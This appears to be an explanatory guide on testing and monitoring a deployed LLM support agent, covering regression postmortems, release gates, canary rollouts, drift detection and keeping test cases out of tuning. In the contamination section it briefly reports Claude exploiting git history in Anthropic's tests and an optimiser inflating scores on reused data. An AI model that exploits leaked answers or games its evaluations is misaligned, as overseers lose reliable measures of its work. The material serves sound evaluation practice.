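The last change was the new length limit in the prompt, which also held most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions, and released it on 16 April with Claude Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

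Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints suggested a vague, general decline. Anthropic at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems.

If the 3% drop means three percentage points, a set like the shop's would need about 900 cases to detect it reliably. But a larger copy of the original evaluations might still have missed it, since only one evaluation in the broader set showed the drop. The idle-session bug is a clearer example of missing coverage. An equivalent test case for the shop would have a customer prove their identity, leave for two hours and return to say "yes, go ahead". If no case includes a long break, the shop could run its 200 cases every night without finding such a bug.

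Anthropic announced several remedies. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will also roll out gradually, with a "soak period" in which problems can appear before the change goes further. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a later test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

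### Testing a prompt line by line

To find the harmful line, Anthropic uses ablation, which means removing one part, keeping everything else the same and running the evaluation again. For a prompt with 12 rules, the shop would make 12 copies, each missing one rule, and compare each copy with the full prompt. With 200 cases, that takes 2,400 trials, which cost about $100 at 4 cents each. Because it is making 12 comparisons, the shop should use the Holm correction.

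Results from one model or one kind of task may not apply to another. In Commey's experiment, the generic rules cut Qwen 2.5's passes on document-based questions from 26 out of 30 to 9, but raised its passes on extracting structured data from 4 to 22. A combined score for Qwen would have shown almost no change, from 30 passes out of 60 to 31. With the same rules, Llama 3's passes on the document questions rose from 19 to 22, a change small enough to be chance.

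Removing one line at a time can miss lines that do harm only together. Anthropic says its length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Jarmak warns that an ablation measures what a part contributes when all the others are present. If two rules about brevity each look harmless, the shop should also try removing both.

### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that decides whether a change can go ahead. *AgentAssay* releases an agent if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of its behaviour, blocks it if any scenario fails, and sends everything else to a person. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) also uses three decisions: promote, hold and roll back. A middle option is sensible because an inconclusive result may mean only that the team needs more trials. The reviewer shouldn't approve the change as a formality.

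Some failures should block a release whatever the average score is. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines quality, cost and speed into one score, but a gate rejects any version that breaks a policy, however high its score. To test this gate, Maiorano removed important safety rules from the prompt of an agent that sorts support tickets. The share of tickets handled within policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the change. This shows that the gate is connected to the right measurements, but not that it would catch a three-point fall, since a change this large would be obvious from a handful of tickets.

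The same gate should apply to a new model, even one that its provider describes as an improvement. Chishti and colleagues argue that the business using the model should decide when to adopt an update, because the provider doesn't know what that business needs. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports that one coding agent's score on software tasks fell from 78.0% to 71.2% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. Another agent's score fell from 76.8% to 75.6%, which is within the usual variation between runs. Prompts and control code written for one model may not suit the next, so the business should test the complete agent.

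### Gradual rollout and rollback

Even a good golden set won't contain everything customers do, so the shop should first give a new version to a small share of them, which engineers call a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a support agent whose new versions start with 1% to 5% of traffic while the team monitors errors and handovers to staff.

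A small canary catches only large problems quickly. Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them, or 100, to the new version. With the same two error risks, detecting a rise in handovers from 22% to 32% takes about two days, and detecting a rise to 25% takes about 19 days. The shop can extend the canary or enlarge it in stages, but it shouldn't conclude from one afternoon without problems that the new version is as good as the old one.

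The shop should compare customers who use the canary with customers who use the old version during the same period. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic can shift while a canary is running. If the shop compared this week's canary with last week's agent, a delivery strike could look like a regression. The paper treats the length of the comparison and the threshold for rolling back as settings to test rather than as rules of thumb. The shop could replay past weeks of data to see how often a proposed threshold would have raised a false alarm.

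Someone also needs the authority to stop the canary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting the stopping condition in advance and recording which versions ran, when and for how many users, and why any rollback happened. It also recommends treating a version edited during the canary as a new candidate. Otherwise, a team could fix a prompt on the third day and release a version with hardly any testing.

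Rolling back restores the old agent but doesn't undo what the new one did. If the new version refunded 40 customers by mistake, the money has gone. The shop needs to list every refund the canary made and decide which mistakes to correct. It could also limit the canary's total refunds per day.

The old version also has to be available. During the *LLM Judges as Raters* study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. Before the shop moves to a new model, it should check how long it can still return to the old one.

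### Small losses that add up

A gate that compares each version only with the one before it can let quality decline for months. Suppose the shop's gate allows a drop of up to two percentage points and has enough cases to enforce that limit. If five releases in a row each make the agent one point worse, all five can pass the gate while the agent's pass rate falls from 90% to 85%.

The solution is to also compare each candidate with a fixed older version, such as the one the shop launched with. If the shop allows a total loss of less than three points from that version, the third release reaches the limit, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing even though it is only one point worse than the release before it.

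The shop can reuse the launch version's saved results, regraded if necessary, instead of running that version again, as long as the cases and the simulated user haven't changed. Running both versions in the same week is still better while the old model exists, because it removes differences caused by the provider's servers.

The shop should keep the same fixed version even when a release fails the comparison. If it substitutes the current agent each time that happens, the comparison no longer limits the total loss. The head of customer service may decide that a cheaper model is worth a lower pass rate, but should make that decision openly and take the whole five-point loss into account.

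## Detecting when real use has moved away from the set

A pass rate can fall even if nobody has changed the agent. Suppose a courier strike delays thousands of parcels, and complaints rise from 5% of the shop's conversations to 20% while order queries fall from 50% to 35%. The agent handles each type of request as well as before, but complaints are the type it handles worst, so its overall pass rate falls. These figures, like the others for the shop, are illustrative.

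| Stratum | Old share | New share | Pass rate | New share × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | 50% | 35% | 96% | 33.6% |
| Refunds | 30% | 30% | 90% | 27.0% |
| Exchanges | 15% | 15% | 84% | 12.6% |
| Complaints | 5% | 20% | 70% | 14.0% |

The weighted pass rate falls from 91.1% to 87.2%, while the cost of failed complaints quadruples from $60 to $240 per 100 conversations. Rerunning the golden set with the old weights would still give about 91.1%, so the shop has to look at its live traffic to notice the problem.

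### Three ways that use can change

| Change | Example | Visible in the requests alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of known requests | More complaints and fewer order queries | Yes |
| A new kind of request | The shop starts selling gift cards, and customers ask for refunds onto them | Usually, if the measure leaves room for something new |
| The same request needs a different answer | The manufacturer recalls the kettle, so every buyer is owed a refund, however old the order | No |

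The kettle recall causes drift in the intended behaviour. Customers may write exactly what they wrote before, but the right response has changed. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the online retailer Trendyol, describes it as a change in the relationship between inputs and answers while the inputs stay the same.

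Adding the agent's responses to the data wouldn't help the shop detect the recall. An unchanged agent will keep handing over refund requests on day 45, so the requests and the responses will both look normal. The shop needs information from elsewhere, such as the recall notice or a rise in the number of decisions that staff reverse. Trendyol's researchers similarly had no column of real outcomes in the table they used, so they had to construct an artificial one for their tests.

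Few teams seem to monitor this kind of change. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found only two that monitored concept drift.

The agent itself can also drift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, retrieval system, tools and refusal rules as possible sources of change, along with users' prompts. The shop's nightly run on fixed cases helps separate these causes. If reviewers fail more live conversations but the nightly pass rate is steady, the requests or the intended behaviour have probably changed.

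### Comparing labelled requests

The simplest way to detect a changed mix is to label each conversation with its stratum and compare the shares. Banks do this with the population stability index, which they use to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones behind a credit model:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

For the shop, order queries contribute about 0.05 and complaints about 0.21, for a total of 0.26. Both shares moved by 15 percentage points, but complaints contribute more because their share quadrupled.

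The index doesn't work if a category is empty. Gift card requests had a share of zero before the shop sold gift cards, and the formula would divide by that zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each share with the mean of the old and new shares:

divergence = ½ Σ old × ln(old / mean) + ½ Σ new × ln(new / mean),

where an empty category adds nothing to its own sum. The shop's divergence is 0.031. Dividing by ln 2 and taking the square root gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no category in common. The shop's distance is 0.21.

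A threshold for one of these measures won't suit another. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) shows that the divergence is about an eighth of the stability index when two samples differ only by chance.

### The customary thresholds

By convention, a stability index below 0.10 requires no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may require a new model. The shop's index of 0.26 is just above the 0.25 cutoff. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cutoffs to a 1994 text by Lewis, who did not tie them to a sample size or to a particular amount of change.

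Small samples can cross the thresholds by chance. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 records in ten equally common categories, with no real change, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time. With 500 records and a true index of 0.10, it almost never reached 0.25. They present this as a missed shift, which is a little unfair, because Lewis's scheme recommends investigation at 0.10, not a new model.

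Karasan and Hekimoğlu give a formula for how much the index varies by chance. When nothing has changed, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories, multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. The table shows the value the index would exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

| Conversations in each sample | 4 categories | 20 categories |
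|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.603 |
| 400 | 0.039 | 0.151 |
| 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.030 |

The top row is approximate, because Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 records in each sample and at least five expected records in each category. With 2,000 conversations a day, the shop can easily detect a real change in its mix of conversations, so it mostly needs to decide whether the change matters.

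The index is a poor guide to how much a change in traffic affects the pass rate or the cost of failures. Suppose complaints rose only to 12% of traffic and order queries fell by the same amount. The index would be 0.07, which is too low to call for action, but the weighted pass rate would fall by 1.8 points, and failed complaints would cost $144 per 100 conversations instead of $60. If a quarter of all traffic moved from order queries to refunds, the index would be 0.32, but the weighted pass rate would fall by only 1.5 points.

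Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding in advance how far any category's share may move, then testing whether it has moved further. This is more sensible than a fixed index, but their method applies the same tolerance to every category, and that tolerance can't exceed the smallest share, which is 5% for the shop. The shop could instead base its tolerance on how far it will let the pass rate fall. Each percentage point of traffic that moves from order queries to complaints lowers the weighted pass rate by 0.26 points, so if the shop will accept a one-point fall, it can tolerate a move of almost four points.

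### Comparing the text itself

Tracking each stratum's share of traffic can't reveal changes within a stratum. If complaints shift from late parcels to broken kettles, complaints may still make up the same share of traffic. An embedding test can detect such a change. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

MAUVE, a measure designed to compare machine-written text with human text, groups text embeddings into clusters and compares how often each sample falls into each cluster. Scores range from near 0 for very different samples to near 1 for similar ones. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used MAUVE to compare prompts. Random samples from the same collection scored 0.96 on average, so the shop should first compare random samples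 of its old conversations with each other to see what score to expect when nothing has changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy is another way to compare old and new texts. It adds the average similarity among the old texts to the average similarity among the new texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. The result is close to zero if the two samples are alike. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares the most recent embeddings with a fixed reference sample. It sets the alarm threshold by shuffling the reference data 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

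The shop could also train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton did with images in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They trained it on half of the old data and half of the new, then tested it on the rest. If nothing has changed, its accuracy will be about 50%, the same as guessing.

A large shift may only slightly raise a classifier's accuracy at telling old conversations from new. After the courier strike, a classifier given only each conversation's stratum would do best by labelling every complaint "new" and every order query "old", and it would be right just 57.5% of the time. That is still distinguishable from chance on 1,000 test conversations, half old and half new, because guessing would exceed about 52.6% only one time in 20.

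The classifier's main advantage is that it can rank conversations by its confidence that they are new. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton suggest having people label the top of that list and checking how well the deployed model does on it, because many shifts are harmless. If the top 50 are mostly about gift cards and the agent handles them badly, the shop has found a change that matters. But the failure rate among those 50 doesn't apply to traffic in general, because the classifier picked the most unusual conversations.

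All of these tests can pick up irrelevant differences. At Trendyol, one test raised an alarm every time, whether or not the researchers had added drift, because some columns contained identifiers. The shop should remove order numbers and dates, which are always new, before it compares conversations.

The tests can also miss changes that affect few customers. The best method in the Trendyol study, a version of maximum mean discrepancy, detected 80.4% of strong artificial drift with 3.2% false alarms, but it was unreliable when the drift affected fewer than 0.6% of the records. If attempts to get a refund on somebody else's order doubled from one in 1,000 conversations to two, these tests would probably not detect it, so the shop should count such attempts directly.

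### Microsoft's ProxyDrift

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a Microsoft system for an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent Microsoft's engineers from seeing what people type, so the system compares labels instead of text.

After each session, a language model inside the protected environment labels the conversation on 17 dimensions, including the user's intent, subject, formality and emotion. Software adds four more labels, such as the length and language of the request. Only the labels leave the protected environment, and the system counts them every day, individually and in pairs.

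ProxyDrift then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between production and the test set on each dimension. A distance of 0.21 means little by itself, so the system also shuffles the test set's percentages among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The alignment score is

alignment = 1 − (actual distance / average shuffled distance),

with negative scores set to zero. For the shop's four strata, the actual distance is 0.211 and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.324, so the alignment is 0.35. Microsoft calls scores below a third bad and scores of at least two-thirds good, which puts the shop's old mix only just above bad. The correction for chance covers random rearrangements of the percentages but not sampling error, so a small sample can still give a misleading score.

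The overall score is a weighted average. Microsoft's experts give more weight to dimensions they consider important, such as intent, and the system reduces the weight of any dimension that overlaps with others. Otherwise, length would be counted almost twice, through word count and character count.

Microsoft also uses ProxyDrift to generate new test requests each week. A basic version picks each label independently, in proportion to its frequency in production. This can produce odd combinations, such as a legal document with a casual tone. The better version links each dimension to the one that best predicts it, forming a tree, and picks each label according to how often it occurs with the linked dimension's label. If a combination is too rare to give a reliable frequency, the system relies more on the label's overall frequency. Another model then turns each set of labels into a request.

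Levit and colleagues tested the system on requests to create Excel files, using a week of production traffic from April 2026.

| Test set | Alignment with production |
|---|---|
| Existing hand-made set | 0.284 |
| Synthetic, labels picked independently | 0.897 |
| Synthetic, labels picked using the tree | 0.917 |

The Excel agent also did worse on the synthetic requests than on the hand-made ones. A judge model scored it from 1 to 5, and its average fell from 4.29 to 3.71 for accuracy and from 3.85 to 3.44 for reliability. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had been inflating the scores.

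The low alignment of the hand-made set is believable because its creators wanted to cover the product's functions, not match real traffic. The high scores for the synthetic sets are much less impressive because Microsoft designed both the score and the generator, and the generator copies the label frequencies that the score checks. Levit and colleagues acknowledge this for the basic version. They credit the tree's small advantage to its more realistic combinations, but the score compares one dimension at a time and can't measure how realistic the combinations are, so the advantage may be chance.

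It is also unclear whether 3.71 is closer than 4.29 to the agent's accuracy with real users. Two requests can have the same labels but differ greatly in difficulty. For example, "I want a refund for my kettle" and "I want a refund for the kettle my sister bought with my voucher" might both be labelled as short, informal refund requests about one product. The synthetic requests could be harder than real ones, perhaps because the generator combines demands awkwardly, or easier, because real users make typos and leave things out. To find out, Microsoft would have to grade the agent on a sample of real requests in the same way.

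Levit and colleagues checked whether the synthetic requests look real. A language model that had to separate 100 human requests from 100 synthetic ones was right 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. When given a list of typical signs of synthetic text, it was right 65% of the time. They also generated requests from labels and had the classifier label those requests. After they revised the labels, the average mismatch between the original labels and the classifier's fell from 0.282 to 0.158, where 0 is perfect. Rarer emotions such as curiosity and uncertainty often came back as "neutral". These checks are useful, but none measures difficulty.

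Labels can still help a team find faults. In a separate test on questions about Excel files, the researchers labelled whether each question depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting. Users seemed less satisfied with answers to all four types, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then found that the software had been dropping details such as formulas and filters to save space. Restoring those details fixed eight of the 20 unsatisfactory answers they rechecked.

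The shop can read its transcripts, so it has less need for synthetic replacements. It could still store a few labels for each conversation, such as the reason for contact, product type, language and message length. If it later has to delete the transcripts, it can keep the label counts and compare one year with the next.

### Whether a shift makes results worse

Seegmiller and Preum tried to measure how much changes in prompts hurt performance. Their study, LENS, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the English prompts by date, user type and location to create 192 settings. In each setting, they trained a model on one group of prompts and tested it on another.

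The study fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. In each setting, it compared a model trained on mismatched data with one trained on data from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer.

| What differed | Average MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
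|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The other comparisons were mostly ties. The overall result in the study's abstract, "large performance drops (73% average loss)", means that the mismatched model lost 73% of the head-to-head comparisons, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. A model can lose most comparisons by giving answers that are only slightly worse. For changes over time, which matter most to a team maintaining a golden set, losses exceeded wins by only seven percentage points.

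The amount of shift does not explain the difference between the rows. According to MAUVE, prompts differed more over time than between user groups, but the losses over time were much smaller. One likely reason is that the two models in each time comparison had overlapping training periods. For example, one might learn from months 0 to 2 and the other from months 0 to 5. The results for user groups and locations are surprisingly one-sided. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts but found that heavy users often reused templates, so models trained on matching data may have seen near-copies of the test prompts.

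The refund agent also runs on a large general model and follows a written policy, whereas the LENS models were small and had learned from a narrow set of past prompts. The study therefore gives the shop a good reason to check for drift, but no estimate of how much its own pass rate will fall. In a small sample that the researchers read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and more specific than early ones, so a simulated customer based on conversations from launch may become less demanding than real customers.

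### What to monitor

Each week, the shop can calculate the share of conversations in each stratum and the share that fits none. The labelling model needs a "none of these" option, or it will label gift card requests as order queries, which hides them. The shop can also run one embedding test or classifier to look for changes within strata.

The reference sample should stay fixed. If complaints rise by one percentage point a week from 5% to 20%, comparing each week with the one before will give a stability index of about 0.002 at most, while comparing with the original mix will eventually give 0.26.

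Teams need to read measures of requests alongside measures of results, such as handovers, repeat contacts and refunds that staff reverse. Rudd and colleagues treat a high test score with low user satisfaction as a sign that the test set does not represent real use. Somebody should also ask the policy owner each month whether any rules, products or legal duties have changed, because these changes won't show up in the requests.

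People will ignore alarms if there are too many. If the shop tested 21 dimensions every day at the 5% level, it would get about one false alarm a day. Weekly tests at the 0.1% level would give about one a year, but the shop would detect real changes more slowly.

### Which transcripts people should read

Suppose the support team can review 100 transcripts a week. A reasonable division would be:

| Transcripts | How the shop picks them | Purpose |
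|---|---|---|
| 60 | At random, 12 from each of the four strata and 12 from "none of these" | Estimating pass rates on live traffic |
| 20 | The ones a classifier is most confident are new | Finding new kinds of request |
| 20 | Reversed refunds, repeat contacts and failures reported by the judge model | Finding serious faults |

Only the 60 random transcripts should count towards the pass rate. The random draw should include conversations that customers abandoned and ones the agent handed over. For each transcript, the reviewer decides whether the agent did the right thing under the current policy, and whether the golden set contains a similar case with the right answer. By checking the golden set, the reviewer may discover a product recall that nobody told the team about.

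The judge model's verdicts can help the shop notice a falling pass rate sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a form of the prediction-powered inference described earlier to monitor a deployed model. In a simulation where questions became harder partway through, the method shortened the average delay before an alarm. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates.

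### When to reweight and when to add cases

| What the shop finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The mix has changed, but live pass rates in each stratum match the golden set | Change the weights |
| Live requests in one stratum fail more often than its cases do | Sample new cases for that stratum |
| Customers are making a new kind of request | Get a ruling from the policy owner and write cases |
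| A familiar request needs a different answer | Get a ruling and correct every affected case |

Reweighting needs no new trials. The shop calculated 87.2% from pass rates it already had, and the margin of error rises only from 4.0 to 4.3 points. When the shop compares two versions of the agent, it should apply the same weights to both. It can also report the pass rate under both the old and current weights, so that readers can tell a change in the agent from a change in the traffic.

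But the 87.2% is correct only if the new complaints are as difficult as the old ones, and complaints caused by a courier strike may well be harder. After four weeks, the reviewers will have read 48 random complaints. If the agent handled 24 of them correctly, its live pass rate on complaints is 50%, compared with 70% on the 50 complaint cases in the golden set. The 20-point difference is slightly larger than its 95% margin of error of 19 points. With the new figure, the weighted pass rate falls to 83.2%, and the shop needs to add some of the strike complaints to its set.

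Reweighting can't account for a new kind of request, because the shop has no pass rate for it. If gift card requests make up 5% of traffic and the agent passes 91.1% of everything else, its overall pass rate could be anywhere from 86.5% to 91.5%. The shop should report that range until it has test cases for gift card requests. Even a rare kind of request needs test cases straight away if a mistake would be expensive.

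New cases should not replace the old ones immediately. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh set of shifted requests. An update that improves the agent's handling of strike complaints could make it worse at ordinary refunds, and only the persistent set would show that.

### Seasonal changes

Naveed and colleagues list telling seasonal variation from real drift as a common problem in monitoring. The shop probably gets more complaints every December, when parcels are late, and more returns every January. It should compare whole weeks, because weekends differ from weekdays, and compare each week with both the same week last year and the fixed reference. If the agent is less than a year old, the shop can work out last year's mix from the support team's old tickets.

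A temporary change still affects customers. During the strike, the shop should calculate the pass rate with the current mix and perhaps send more complaints to staff. It can wait to change the standard weights until the new mix has lasted for, say, eight weeks and last year's figures don't explain it. For December, it can keep a separate set of weights and use them to test the agent in November, while there is time to fix any problems.

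## Keeping the cases out of training and tuning

Fresh cases from live traffic soon become contaminated, which means they have influenced the agent they are meant to test. Suppose the agent fails one of the strike complaints, and an engineer adds a line to the prompt that makes it pass. The agent can now handle that complaint, but the pass is much weaker evidence that it can handle the next customer's.

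### How cases reach the agent

| Route | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Training by a provider | The shop publishes 20 cases in a blog post, and a later model trains on them | Keep cases private and check each provider's terms |
| Fine-tuning by the shop | The lamp transcript becomes a test case and also a training example | Assign each customer's conversations to one use before building either set |
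| Prompts and retrieval indexes | An engineer pastes REF-014 into the prompt as an example | Search the prompt and the index for case text before each run |
| Test environment | A file with the required outcome sits where the agent's tools can read it | Store answers and graders elsewhere, and rebuild the environment for every trial |
| Repeated tuning | An engineer tries 20 prompts on the same cases and keeps the best | Measure the winner on cases that played no part in the choice |

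Running the shop's cases can expose them to model providers. The agent's provider receives the customer's messages, the simulated user's provider receives the private instructions, and the judge model's provider may receive the required outcome. Business contracts often rule out training on such data, but the shop should check the terms of all three providers, including any that apply separately to trial accounts and feedback buttons.

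Rudd and colleagues recommend a private set collected after the model's training cutoff. They count every stage of training as a possible source of leaks, from pretraining on web text to later tuning on examples and human preferences. A case written in November 2026 is newer than the training data of any model on sale that month, but a model the team adopts a year later may have been trained on more recent data.

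An agent with web search can look up the answer to a published case during the trial, even if it wasn't trained on that case. Benchmarks built from public software projects are especially vulnerable because the repaired code is often online too.

The environment can also leak answers. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage from the code history in git, a tool that saves earlier versions of files. The refund agent has no code history, but it might find a handover ticket from the last trial that gives "expired window" as the reason. If the agent saves notes about customers between conversations, restoring the order database won't delete those notes.

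*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model improved a prompt. Accuracy on the test questions reached 95.3% when the model could see those questions and the results on them, compared with 73.4% when the questions were withheld.

### Picking the best of several equal prompts

A team can overfit to a golden set without reading any of its cases. Suppose the shop writes several prompts that would each handle 90% of customers' requests correctly, tries them all on the same 100 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the average result if the prompts' failures are unrelated.

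| Prompts tried | Winner's score on the 100 cases | Winner's score on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 90% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 90% |

With 20 prompts, there is a 69% chance that at least one scores 95% or more, and the team will probably think it has found an improvement.

In practice, prompts tend to fail on the same hard cases, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose that, as in the shop's baseline, every prompt always passes 86 of the 100 cases and passes each of the other 14 a little over a quarter of the time. The best of 20 then averages 93.3%. That gain is all luck between trials, so the winner would score about 90% if it were run again on the same cases. But a prompt that happens to suit these 100 cases will score well on them every time, and only fresh cases will show that it does worse on others.

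*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse. The researchers tuned prompts for 11 open models on maths and law questions, using two tuning methods. On average, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and method. That gap probably overstates the problem. The reference gives better prompts hardly any extra weight, so it is close to a plain average of the shortlist, and the winner may deserve part of its lead. When the researchers chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the result was 0.2 to 1.8 points below the winner's original score, which is a fairer estimate of how much that score was inflated.

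Tuning usually involves reading the failures and writing the next version to fix them, as well as picking the best version. *RRSI* (2026), which studies automatic changes to an agent's control code, describes three ways this can go wrong: the changes may encode patterns specific to the test cases, noise may favour a candidate, or the code may become more complicated in ways that raise the score without improving the agent.

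### Evidence from automatic prompt optimisation

An automatic prompt optimiser is a model that reads an agent's failures, rewrites the agent's prompt, tests the new version and repeats. It can try far more versions than an engineer, so it can also overfit faster.

Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to improve prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions that guided the choice and 5.2 points on questions the optimiser had never seen. The gap was especially wide on a set of legal questions, where one model gained 20 points on the first group but only two on the second, and the other gained 12 and then lost two. (The second group had only 49 questions, so two points is a single question.)

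*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose a prompt, then tested it on 500 tasks about different topics. The score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the difference to the small sample and a noisy judge model rather than to memorised answers.

Scores on tuning cases and held-out cases sometimes hardly differ. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tuned prompts on 150 clinical notes, then scored another 150 only once, with similar results. However, the study measured how well the outputs of different prompts agreed, not whether they were right.

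Tuned prompts do less well on new kinds of tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), the optimiser GEPA improved an agent on one group of command-line tasks, but the tuning helped little or did harm when new tasks arrived. *TextReg* (2026) warns that a tuned prompt can do well on unseen cases from the same source and still get worse on harder or slightly different ones. A prompt tuned on the shop's ordinary complaints could pass a sealed set of ordinary complaints and then do badly during a courier strike.

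Tuning therefore usually helps, but by less than the tuning score suggests. The gap may depend on whether the optimiser sees the cases or only the scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude build machine learning models on eight datasets. When Claude saw only its scores, results on the reused data stayed close to results on separate data. When the researchers gave it the examples and told it to maximise the score at all costs, the reused-data score was more than 10% too good at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

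They also cite studies of older benchmarks in which reuse did surprisingly little damage. Models scored lower on new test sets for two image benchmarks, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Another study found little overfitting in over 100 machine learning competitions. This is only partly reassuring for the shop, because the reused sets in the main score-only experiments had at least 5,000 examples and the shop has 200 cases.

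### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 make reusing a test set safer by limiting what people learn from it, so they are less able to adapt to its particular cases. For example, three scores, each from 0 to 200, have more than eight million possible combinations (201³), while three yes-or-no answers have only eight.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) first demonstrated the danger with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data. They picked 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a model. The model was over 63% accurate on the test set because they had used that set to choose the features.

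Thresholdout compares a prompt's score on the development cases, which the engineer can see, with its score on the sealed cases. Suppose the prompt scores 93% on the development cases and the threshold is four points. If the sealed score is within about four points of that, the engineer gets back the 93%. If the scores are further apart, the engineer gets the sealed score with random noise added, which uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the engineer gets no more answers. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold so that nobody can work out the sealed score by probing it.

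With enough data, Thresholdout guarantees that every answer is close to the true value, however the analyst uses the earlier answers. It can handle a very large number of questions because only those that reveal overfitting use up the budget. But the paper's formula requires about 4.5 million cases for 20 questions with a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use. Looser settings worked in their experiment, which still used 10,000 test examples.

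Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solve the narrower problem of keeping a competition's leaderboard accurate. Their algorithm gives a participant a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This guarantees that the best score on display stays close to the true performance of the best entry so far, but other entries may not get an accurate score.

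In one version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two entries. For the shop's earlier comparison of two agents, that was 2.2 points, so a new version would need at least five more passes out of 200. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 entries from a real competition through the Ladder. The rankings hardly changed, but there had been little overfitting to prevent. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the shop's engineers should share one running best score instead of each having their own.

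Bertran and colleagues recently simplified the Ladder further by telling Claude only whether each model beat the previous best. Claude did at least as well on all eight datasets as it had with full scores. With 5,000 cases, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, they guarantee that the measured score is within 2.4 to 4.7 points of the true score, depending on how many improvements have occurred. With 200 cases, the same formula gives a margin of 12 to 23.5 points.

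*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines yes-or-no feedback with a test that gets stricter over time. A language model proposed changes to a classification program for 200 rounds, using the same 2,000 or 10,000 test cases each round. All the changes accepted by the combined method were real improvements, while up to 20.7% of those accepted by other methods were not. However, accepting the highest scorer each time led to almost the same final result, so the false improvements did little lasting damage in this experiment.

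The method would be very strict for the shop. Suppose two versions of the agent disagree on 19 of the 200 cases. If half of the method's error allowance goes to the comparison, the new version would have to win 16 of the 19 in the first round. If no version had been accepted by the tenth round, a new version would have to win 18.

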